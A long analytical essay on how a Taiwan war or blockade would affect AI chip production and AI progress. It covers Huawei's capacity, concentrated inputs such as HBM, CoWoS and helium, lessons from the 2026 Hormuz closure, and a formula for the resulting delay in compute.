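A halt in Taiwan could also ease Huawei's worst shortage, which is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia takes about half of the world's HBM but would have little use for it without processors from TSMC, so South Korean companies would have large amounts of unsold memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as China's memory makers can supply to Huawei, so smuggling 1.4% of Nvidia's share to Huawei would double that supply. But SMIC might not make enough working processor dies to use much more memory than that, and South Korea would be under heavy pressure to stop the trade.

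The argument that the United States would keep its lead rests mostly on the chips it already has. If American data centres get 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, in line with their share of the world's AI compute since 2022, they will add about 16.5 million H100-equivalents that year. Huawei would need almost 19 years to produce that many at its 2026 rate. Even on the optimistic path, it would take until about 2030, when new fabs in Arizona and Japan might be replacing some of Taiwan's output. American companies also have chips from earlier years and from Google and Amazon, so their lead is larger than these figures show.

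*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, tentatively makes this case. It notes that China also relies on Taiwan for much of its computing power, while the United States would still have Intel and the chip plants in Arizona. But it describes the balance as uncertain and dependent on how quickly American production grows compared with Chinese production.

The same post raises a risk that has little to do with production. China might use a blockade to demand better access to TSMC or Western chipmaking tools, and an American government that did not think AI very important might agree. China would gain far more from that deal than from Huawei's small head start in production.

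China's fabs might not run normally in a war either. They use foreign machines, so sanctions could cut off their spare parts and repairs, much as Mark Liu said would happen to a captured TSMC. SMIC has worked around restrictions for years, so it would probably last longer than a fab that had just lost all its suppliers. The United States could also bomb Chinese fabs or hit them with cyberattacks, and China could do the same to fabs in Arizona. China could also pressure foreign chipmakers without attacking, by withholding minerals they need.

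For a halt in 2027, I find the American case stronger, because a lead of several years in installed chips would outlast a year or two of lost production.

The comparison is much less certain for 2032. Kung's projections imply that the United States will have about 17% of advanced capacity by then. If Arizona could package all of its chips, Nvidia might keep roughly that share of its output, but a somewhat smaller share of its computing power, because Arizona's processes lag behind Taiwan's.

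On an optimistic estimate, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. If Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028, the two companies could therefore produce similar amounts once Taiwan's production stopped. If Nvidia's output doubled instead, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 6–9% of it, and chips made in Arizona alone would keep Nvidia ahead. Huawei could also grow further by 2032, especially if it succeeds in stacking its processor dies, which it plans to do in AI chips from 2030.

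The United States would have far more chips installed than China by 2032. Even at the optimistic production rate for 2030, Huawei would need four to six years to match just the US share (72%) of Nvidia's 2028 output. China would overtake the United States only if it expanded memory production quickly and Taiwan's chip production stopped for a long time.

Even Huawei's present output makes a war in Taiwan less likely to stop AI progress everywhere. Its 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 are slightly more than Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the American lead in AI as generally measured in months. Chinese labs with a modest flow of new chips could probably keep improving their models while Taiwan's fabs stood idle. But those chips would go to Chinese companies, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still depend on the chips they had and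 on whatever Arizona, South Korea and Japan could make without Taiwan.

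## Inputs that stay concentrated and what past supply shocks show

A fab in Arizona could survive a war over Taiwan undamaged and still stop producing AI chips. It needs machines, chemicals and gases from other countries, and its chips must be packaged with memory before a data centre can use them. Several of these inputs come mainly from one country or even one company, so the share of production that survives a conflict can be much smaller than the share located outside the conflict zone.

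Past shortages look more reassuring because leading chipmakers kept producing through all the recent ones, including months of disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. But in those cases the scarce goods still existed somewhere, and ships could still reach Taiwan.

### Where the inputs come from

The figures below are approximate, and most companies do not publish their stocks.

| Input | Main source | Usual stock | Time to replace the source | Spreading out in 2026? |
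|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML), 100% | Installed machines and some spare parts | Ten years or more | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, about 80% | Weeks | 3–5 years | Slowly, towards the US |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan, nearly all | Weeks | 2–3 years | Not yet, but Arizona plants are coming |
| EUV photoresist | Japan, about 90% | Months | A year or more | A little |
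| Insulating film for substrates | Japan (Ajinomoto), over 95% | Not published | Several years | No |
| Helium | US and Canada 46%, Qatar 33% (2025) | Weeks to months | Months to switch supplier | Away from Qatar, towards the US |
| Refined rare earths | China, about 90% | Months | 5–10 years | Slowly |
| Gallium | China, about 99% | Months | A few years | Barely |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest layers of a chip. If it stopped deliveries, nobody could equip a new leading-edge fab. Existing fabs would keep running, because each machine lasts for many years, until they needed parts or repairs that their own engineers could not manage. ASML is also based in the Netherlands, far from any fighting around Taiwan. Its monopoly is therefore a less urgent problem in a Taiwan war than its 100% market share suggests.

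Memory would run out much faster, because every AI chip needs it. Most of it comes from South Korea, but some Korean memory now depends on Taiwan. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls it. SK Hynix used to make its own base dies but buys them from TSMC for HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin chips. In April 2026, TSMC listed HBM base dies among the products that use its 3-nanometre process, which so far runs only in Taiwan. Samsung makes its own base dies. SK Hynix could go back to older memory, but Nvidia would then have to use chips designed for that memory.

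Micron is American but makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, so a blockade could hurt it more directly than it would hurt its Korean rivals. Its new fab in Idaho is due to produce its first wafers in 2027.

Japan supplies most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used to transfer a circuit pattern to the wafer. Photoresist spoils within months, which limits how much a fab can store. Japan also dominates the supply of materials for substrates, the small circuit boards under finished chips. Nearly all high-end substrates contain an insulating film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. These suppliers would probably keep delivering to fabs in Arizona if the fighting stayed near Taiwan, but in the most violent CSIS war games the fighting spread to bases in Japan.

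China would very probably withhold minerals in a war with the United States. The damage would be slow, because rare earths go mostly into magnets and other parts of chipmaking machines, and gallium goes mainly into power and radio chips rather than AI processors. Toolmakers and companies that make electrical equipment for data centres would probably run short before the fabs did.

The effect of losing an input also depends on how many processors are left to use it. If a war left 20% of the world's processor dies, memory production could fall by 60% and still be twice what those dies need. But if packaging fell by 95%, only a quarter of those dies could become finished chips, leaving 5% of the prewar supply. A war over Taiwan would cut packaging more than any other input, so new packaging plants elsewhere would help more than a second source of almost anything else.

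Any list of concentrated inputs is probably incomplete. Hur and Samtani (2026), in *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, cite a global survey in which most companies understood their supply risks only as far as their direct suppliers. A chipmaker with three suppliers may not know that all of them depend on the same factory.

### One wafer from Phoenix

TSMC's Arizona fab makes the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but most of the other steps still involve Asia:

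| Step | Where it happens in late 2026 | Does it need Asia? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the blank silicon wafer | Mainly Japan | Mostly |
| 2. Print the circuits | Phoenix | Yes, for photoresist and other materials |
| 3. Make the memory stacks | Mainly South Korea | Yes |
| 4. Join dies and memory with CoWoS | Taiwan | Yes |
| 5. Mount the result on a substrate | Taiwan, with substrates from Japan and Taiwan | Yes |
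| 6. Test the finished chip | Mainly Taiwan | Yes |
| 7. Build it into a server | Mexico, Taiwan and the US | Partly |

The wafer leaves Arizona after the second step, and the chips cut from it may not return to North America until the seventh. If Taiwan were cut off between those steps, the Phoenix plant could keep making wafers but have nowhere to send them.

Amkor and TSMC could do steps 4 and 5 in Arizona once their plants there open, probably between 2027 and 2029. GeekRadar points out that TSMC has not said which chips its Arizona packaging lines will handle. If they handle AI chips, a processor made in Phoenix would need Korean memory and Japanese materials but might not need anything from Taiwan. Ships from South Korea and Japan can cross the Pacific without passing Taiwan, so this supply chain could keep working during a blockade of the island, but it would fail if the war spread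 to either country.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The biggest recent shock began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, more than 100 ships a day passed through it, carrying about a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to S&P Global. The Gulf also supplied about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, flush out machines and find leaks, and have no good substitute for it.

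In early coverage, Tom's Hardware wrote that a helium shortage could cause significant problems if it lasted more than two weeks. heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* cited a New York Times warning that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix might struggle to keep their production lines running.

Taiwan looked especially exposed. It got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Taiwan's chip production grew quickly over the same period. TSMC said in April that it bought helium from several suppliers in different regions, but some of them may have been selling gas from the same Qatari plants.

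Epoch AI was much less worried. Its 10 April analysis rated the risk to Asian fabs as low even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The war had raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, but TSMC spent less than 3% of its revenue on power, so it could pay far more or pass the cost on to Nvidia.

In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 and pays suppliers about $10,000, most of it to TSMC. If all $10,000 went to TSMC and 3% of it paid for power, the power would cost $300. A tenfold rise in electricity prices would add $2,700, or about 7% of the GPU's price.

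The same reasoning applied to helium. Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmaking uses about 24% of the world's supply. Chipmakers can also pay more than most other users. If a third of the supply disappeared and chipmakers kept everything they needed, other users would have to cut their total use by about 43%. The author warned that he was not an expert on war or energy and knew even less about helium. His forecast rested mainly on the economics of chips.

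After the United States and Iran agreed in June to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, traffic recovered to about a third of its peacetime level (Commanay and Pheby, 2026), but new attacks in July drove ships away again. LNG cargoes leaving the Gulf fell from nearly 0.8 a day in late June to 0.2 by 15 July (Infrastructure Today, *Strait of Hormuz Conflict Stalls Persian Gulf LNG Exports, S&P Global Says*). By mid-August, traffic was close to a standstill (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*).

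| Quarter of 2026 | Shipping through the strait | TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | Mostly shut from the end of February | $35.9 billion |
| April–June | Mostly shut until the June agreement | $40.2 billion |
| July–September | Briefly about a third of normal, then far less | $46.7 billion |
| October–December | Still "effectively" closed in mid-October | $52.3–54.3 billion (forecast) |

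TSMC's revenue rose by 30% between the first quarter and the third. Third-quarter revenue (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*) was above the range TSMC had forecast in July. During the war, the company also raised its 2026 growth forecast from above 30% to slightly above 40%.

Higher prices can also raise revenue, so TSMC's revenue growth doesn't prove that it made more chips. But Epoch AI estimates that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose 65% from the second quarter to the third, which also suggests that production increased. Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was 783% higher than a year earlier (Kwon (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*), but this is weaker evidence because a memory shortage can raise a memory maker's profit even if output falls.

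Industry reports support the same conclusion. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that, as of the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruptions from the helium shortage. Epoch AI's April forecast for fabs therefore held until at least then.

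Chipmakers' costs rose slightly. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes less advanced chips, expected the helium shortage to lower its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. TSMC warned in April that chemicals and gases would probably become more expensive, but its gross margin rose by 1.5 percentage points in the next quarter. The loss of Gulf oil also reduced the supply of naphtha, a liquid from refineries that chemical companies turn into materials for chips and packaging. Chiang (2026), in *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials*, described rising costs in July but no direct shortage of chips.

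### How chipmakers replaced the helium

Helium stocks gave chipmakers some time, though less than their size suggests. TSMC typically holds several months' worth. Stored helium escapes at about 1% a day, according to Technical Review Middle East. At that rate, a 90-day supply would last only about 64 days.

Recycling probably helped more. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, so it has to buy only a tenth to a fifth as much as a fab that recovers none. Intel and Micron already got most of their helium from American sources.

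Asian chipmakers then switched to suppliers in the United States. By July, the country had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). This replaced one concentrated source with another, as Wang's later article points out. The change helps fabs in Arizona, which can get the gas without an ocean crossing, but for a fab in Taiwan, helium from Texas is no safer from a blockade than helium from Qatar.

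On 10 July, China banned helium exports. An economist in ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026) said the ban was probably meant to protect China's own chipmakers. China makes 15% or less of the helium it uses and exports little, so the ban had less effect than its timing suggests. A similar ban by the United States would have done much more harm, because Asian fabs had just come to depend on American helium.

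Other users had to do without some of their helium. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described a continuing shortage that affected a range of industries. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) had expected something similar within chipmaking, where the main danger was that fabs would gradually move scarce capacity to their most profitable products. That would hurt carmakers but probably help AI companies.

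The strait was also not completely closed. Only a dozen commodity ships were visible crossing it over one weekend in late September, but producers were still exporting oil on tankers that had switched off their transponders (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*). LNG traffic was picking up again by the end of the month, according to Euronews' *Middle East oil exports rise as LNG traffic through Hormuz picks up* (2026). And Taiwan had bought only about a third of its gas from Qatar.

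### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drones and missiles also hit Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf, and the attacks on Amazon's sites interrupted its cloud services, Epoch AI reported. These were not AI data centres, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, an AI data centre under construction for OpenAI that is due to use more than a gigawatt of power at first and eventually five.

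The direct danger to AI as a whole was limited because few of the world's AI chips are in the Gulf. Epoch AI's author doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. The attacks still weaken the assumption that chips already installed would be safe in a war over Taiwan. Iran needed only a few weeks to turn commercial data centres into targets. American data centres are much farther from any likely enemy, but China has longer-range weapons than Iran and more ways to launch cyberattacks.

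Epoch AI thought the war's most important direct effect on AI might be on funding. Gulf investors had reportedly planned up to $300 billion of AI investments, and much of their money comes from oil and gas. But Epoch AI estimated that these investors actually spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, while worldwide capital spending on AI might soon exceed $1 trillion a year. TSMC's sales kept growing, so any loss of Gulf money has not visibly reduced chip orders.

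### Smaller shocks

The 2021 chip shortage is a reason not to assume that rich buyers can always outbid others. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, and makers of computers and other electronics took the capacity. When car sales recovered, carmakers could not get it back. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese plant worsened the shortage, and carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than they had planned.

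Many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars, so a carmaker could have paid ten times the price and still made money on the car. Being able to pay more did not help much in the short run, because foundries had committed their capacity to other customers, a new batch of chips took months to make, and a carmaker could not simply use a different chip. World chip sales meanwhile rose by about a quarter that year. Paying more is less likely to secure custom parts than helium or electricity, and an AI chip's memory and packaging are closer to custom parts.

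Lasers in many lithography machines need neon, and two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade supply. Both stopped production after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Prices rose several-fold, but no major chipmaker had to shut down. Chipmakers had built up stocks and found other suppliers after a price spike in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Producers in China and South Korea increased their output. Chipmakers were also lucky that demand for chips fell later in 2022.

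The magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 3 April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, damaged the fabs themselves. TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours, and most of the rest within about three days. The company found no damage to its EUV machines and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion ($90 million).

That recovery is a poor guide to what would happen in a war, because the buildings were sound, TSMC still had power and water, and its engineers could go straight back to work. Suppliers could also send people and spare parts by air. In a blockade, even light damage could keep a machine out of use for months if the part it needed was in the Netherlands or Japan.

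China's 2025 mineral controls are the closest of these cases to a deliberate cut-off. In April, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week, and Suzuki paused production of one of its cars in Japan. Ford could easily have paid more for the few magnets in each car, but they could not legally leave China without a licence.

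In October, China announced broader rules that would have covered materials for making advanced chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China agreed to suspend the rules for a year. No leading-edge fab had stopped by then, but the controls had not lasted long enough to show how a fab would cope with a complete ban. The United States could also offer lower tariffs in exchange for minerals, but it would have much less to offer in a war.

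### When money doesn't help

Outbidding works when an input still exists, others use it, and a ship or plane can deliver it. Helium met these conditions in 2026 because the United States had plenty, hospitals and laboratories also used it, and suppliers could ship it to Taiwan.

Taiwan has only about 11 days of gas in reserve, yet TSMC kept growing for months after Qatar's exports collapsed, because tankers from other countries kept arriving. If China blockaded Taiwan and stopped those tankers, TSMC's ability to afford ten times the price for power would not help. Sanctions or export bans could also cut off a fab's supplies even when there is no shortage.

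If Taiwan's packaging plants stopped, AI companies could bid only against one another for the CoWoS capacity left elsewhere. Higher prices would determine which companies got chips, but they wouldn't increase the supply for years.

Money also does little to speed up repairs. Iranian strikes damaged the gas facility in Qatar that produced much of the world's helium, and heise reported that repairs could take years. The shortage was still going on seven months later. Chipmakers got through it because North America already produced more helium than Qatar did. AI companies will not have a second source of CoWoS until the packaging plants in Arizona are running, and that source will be much smaller than Taiwan's.

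## What losing Taiwan's output would do to AI progress

If Taiwan stopped making AI chips, AI companies would keep the chips they already had, and fabs elsewhere would still make some new ones. On simple assumptions, the world's installed compute would end up roughly one to three years behind where it would otherwise have been, and further behind if the surviving fabs could not keep increasing their output. The delay depends on what share of production survives and how fast production was growing, but very little on the industry's size. The effect on AI progress is less certain, because researchers disagree about how far better algorithms can make up for missing chips.

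### Ten times the chips, nearly the same delay

Suppose, as an illustration, that the world makes 100 units of AI compute a year and that 10% of production would survive a war over Taiwan. The war would leave 10 units a year. Now suppose that production grows tenfold before the war, to 1,000 units, and that the surviving share rises to 15%. The war would then leave 150 units a year, which is more than the world made before the expansion but 85% less than AI companies were expecting.

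The loss is easier to judge as a delay. Let output grow by a factor g each year, and let a share s of it survive and keep growing at the same pace. In the long run, installed compute then falls behind its old path by:

delay in years = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g)

The delay is the time production normally takes to grow by the same factor that the war cut it. If a tenth of production survives, that is the time the industry needs to grow tenfold. The table shows the delay in years if output doubles every year.

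| Surviving share | 1 year into the war | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 42% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The three shares roughly match figures for production outside Taiwan: 3- to 5-nanometre capacity in 2025, Kung's projection for the United States in 2030, and TrendForce's much broader projection for all other countries in 2030. The surviving share could be lower than any of them. For finished AI chips, it is close to zero until packaging plants open elsewhere, and each year it stays at zero puts compute another year behind.

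The delay starts small because companies keep the chips already in data centres. With a 10% surviving share, the installed stock grows by 10% in the first year of the war instead of doubling. That growth would normally take under two months, so the stock ends the year about ten months behind. As the war goes on, the old chips become a smaller fraction of the stock companies would otherwise have had, and the delay approaches its long-run value.

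Chips also wear out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years. Fast growth makes this less of a problem at first, because most of the stock is new. If chips last five years and output had been doubling every year, a complete halt in production would shrink the stock by about 3% after one year, 10% after two and nearly half after four. Owners would probably run old chips for longer in a shortage, since one reason to retire a chip is that a better one is for sale.

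The length of the delay depends as much on the growth rate as on the surviving share. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the three long-run delays shrink to 2.5, 2.1 and 0.9 years. But if output took ten years to grow tenfold, as it might in a more mature industry, a 10% surviving share would mean a ten-year delay. If growth had slowed by the late 2030s, a war then could therefore set AI back by more years than one in 2028, even with more fabs outside Taiwan.

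### When a bigger industry does help

A larger industry helps with any goal that needs a fixed amount of compute, even though the industry's size does not appear in the formula. Suppose some AI system requires 2,000 units of installed compute, output doubles every year, and each world starts the war with a stock equal to one year's output.

| Output when the war starts | Surviving share | Years to reach 2,000 units without a war | Years with a war | Delay |
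|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | 10% | 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 a year | 10% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 a year | 15% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The larger world gets there more than four years sooner despite the war, mostly because it built the chips before the war. If the system needed only 900 units, the larger world would already have them when the war began, so losing chip supply could not delay the system.

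The value of expanding chip production depends on how much compute transformative AGI requires. If production grew for a few more years before a war, the war would no longer prevent AI from reaching the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range for that requirement, but the extra growth would make little difference to reaching the high end.

### What would change the delay

The formula assumes that fabs outside Taiwan keep growing as fast as the whole industry did before the war. They probably could not, because TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, and better processes are part of the reason compute grows so quickly. If 15% of production survives but then grows by only 40% a year instead of doubling, the delay is 3.8 years after five years of war and 6.7 after ten, and it keeps rising, so slow growth can eventually do more harm than the initial loss.

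Emergency building shortens the delay. If the trend is a doubling every year, each extra doubling of the surviving output takes one year off the delay. Raising the surviving share from 15% to 30% would cut the long-run delay from 2.7 years to 1.7. Returning to the old path would take almost three doublings on top of normal growth.

The first new fabs would normally take three to five years. A government at war could speed this up by waiving permits and paying for crews to work around the clock, and ASML could send other countries the machines Taiwan had ordered. Engineers who know how to raise the yield would be much harder to find.

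A blockade that left Taiwan's fabs intact would cause a much shorter delay. If 10% of production continued for a year, and Taiwan then resumed at its prewar level and doubled output every year, the long-run delay would be about ten months. Bloomberg Economics (2026) warns that fabs left idle for lack of supplies could take months to start exporting again. If that stretched the disruption to a year and a half, the delay would be about 15 months.

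AI companies could also take over capacity that now makes other chips. The four big American designers used about 12% of advanced processor output in 2025. If a war left 10% of that output and all of it went to AI, they would have 83% of their former supply of processor dies, and the long-run delay would be only about three months. That is the best case for reallocation, and it has two large problems:

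- Dies from a converted phone line would still have to wait until packaging plants opened outside Taiwan.
- The more of the industry AI takes over in peacetime, the less is left to convert. If AI already used half of all advanced wafers, the same 10% could replace only a fifth of its supply, and the delay would be 2.3 years.

Phone makers would also pay a lot to keep their wafers. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales in a war over Taiwan, so the survival of its phone business would depend on outbidding other buyers.

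A single AI company might escape much of the delay by taking chips from its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one company could own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. If a company with 20% somehow got the rest, it would have five times as much compute, equivalent to 2.3 years of growth if compute doubles every year. The most advanced models depend on the largest developer's compute, which could grow this way even if the world's total did not.

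*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation posted online in 2025, assumes that the American government would force such a merger. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In the simulation, an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, and the leading company immediately gets its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. Its compute had been growing about 3.4-fold a year. Under the delay formula, the loss of supply would set the company back 2.0 to 2.4 years, and the merger would shorten that delay by about nine months.

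The simulation also includes a Chinese company, whose compute grows fivefold a year. If progress is proportional to compute and the invasion comes in November 2026, the two companies have done the same amount of computing by late 2028. This result is unreliable because the simulated invasion doesn't slow the Chinese company's growth, even though much of China's compute comes from chips that TSMC makes.

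### How long it would take to replace TSMC

Published estimates of the recovery time range from under two years to about fifteen. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction from a 2022 discussion that the world's microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

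The forum post doesn't explain where the report's 20-month figure comes from. The figure is plausible if it means the time Samsung or Intel would need to bring an existing process close to TSMC's. It is far too short a time to replace TSMC's output, because even TSMC needed four and a half years to get AI chips into volume production in Arizona. Under the delay formula with yearly doubling, a long-run delay of 20 months would require a surviving share of about 31%, well above any realistic figure for AI chips in the next few years.

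The 15-year estimate seems much too pessimistic. It assumes that the world would lose TSMC's engineers and Taiwan's specialised suppliers along with the fabs, and that replacing their knowledge would take longer than replacing the buildings. Losing that knowledge would be a real problem, but the prediction would come true only if the loss also disabled fabs in other countries. Bloomberg Economics calculates from 2024 capacity data that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. The remaining output would still far exceed what the world made in the early 2000s.

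Bloomberg Economics also models the knock-on effects of a war, including lost Taiwanese materials and packaging, blocked shipping and Chinese export bans. In its model, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%. If AI compute fell by the same amount and then resumed doubling every year, it would be two years behind its previous trend in the long run. Production of AI chips would probably fall further than that of electronics in general, because AI chips depend more heavily on TSMC's newest processes and on packaging in Taiwan.

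Sanders's "handful of years" therefore still looks like the best rough estimate for a war that destroyed the fabs. TSMC's Arizona fab has made the lower end of that range somewhat more likely, because it is already running with good yields and its staff would still know how to operate it if Taiwan were cut off.

How Taiwan lost its fabs would also affect the recovery. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason compare demolishing the fabs with quietly sabotaging them. Engineers could contaminate the optics of EUV machines or alter photomasks, the patterned plates used to print circuits, without touching the buildings. This would deny an invader the use of the fabs and might leave Taiwan with less to rebuild if it won. Individual engineers would have the access and knowledge to do this even against the government's wishes.

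Yadav and Reason also consider evacuating key staff to Japan or South Korea. Moving all of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees would be impractical, so Taiwan would have to choose a small group whose skills nobody else had. This group could speed up production in other countries, where growth after the first shock matters most. But some might not want to return after the war, which would slow the recovery in Taiwan.

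In the meantime, AI companies could use chips made on older processes. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on such chips might cost 10 to 20 times as much as on the latest ones, or perhaps less. Their estimate is for Chinese fabs, but the same would apply to older fabs in America or Europe. For a company with a fixed budget, a tenfold increase in cost would mean losing 90% of its compute. Even so, the estimate suggests that a world without any leading-edge fabs could continue to train large models, though more slowly and with much more electricity.

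### From compute to capability

A delay in compute may not delay AI progress by the same amount. The most direct attempt to connect the two uses "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

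- Y = F(A × C). The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A.
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Algorithms improve at a speed that depends on experimental compute E, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The exponent β allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and λ sets how much more compute speeds up the search.

Under the second equation, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithms can therefore improve steadily only if experimental compute keeps growing. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

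Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so comparing them separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened a little for the largest models, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive.

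The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. This delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown.

OpenAI's projections imply slower growth in compute, whereas a war would first cause a sudden drop. If the surviving fabs' output then grew at the old pace, compute would follow its old path a few years late, and under this model a 2.7-year delay in compute would delay the time horizon by 2.7 years. If output grew more slowly, the delay would increase at each milestone, as in the OpenAI forecast. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at the historical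 rate, which would be unlikely with TSMC's newest fabs out of action.

The forecast's calendar dates are already outdated. METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about four weeks, which is two doublings from one week. At that rate, models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, two years before the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for a world without any slowdown.

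This conclusion depends little on exactly how METR measures the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the one-month date by only about four months.

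The faster pace also counts against the theory behind the forecast. Time horizons doubled every seven months in the data Whitfill and colleagues used, so the growth rate of time horizons has nearly doubled. But the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023. Strict proportionality could still hold if AI companies devoted a fast-rising share of their chips to research. Otherwise, something besides compute has been speeding up progress, and a chip shortage might slow it less than the model implies.

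### Could better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Many useful ideas in AI needed surprisingly little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the original experiments. Google researchers trained the first transformers on a single machine with eight GPUs, and nearly all current language models use that design. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could test without training a model.

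Barnett then found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would limiting each project to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A war over Taiwan would restrict access to chips much less than these caps, since American companies would keep millions of chips. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and Barnett projects a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. If that doubling continued, the median would not reach a million H100s until around 2038. A large lab would therefore still have enough chips for one experiment, though it might have to run fewer experiments at once.

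The study probably understates the need for compute. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed ideas and much of the work of checking that a good idea still helps in a large model. It also covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and only open models, whereas the largest companies keep many of their methods secret. But researchers short of chips would use them more carefully and might look for ideas that need fewer.

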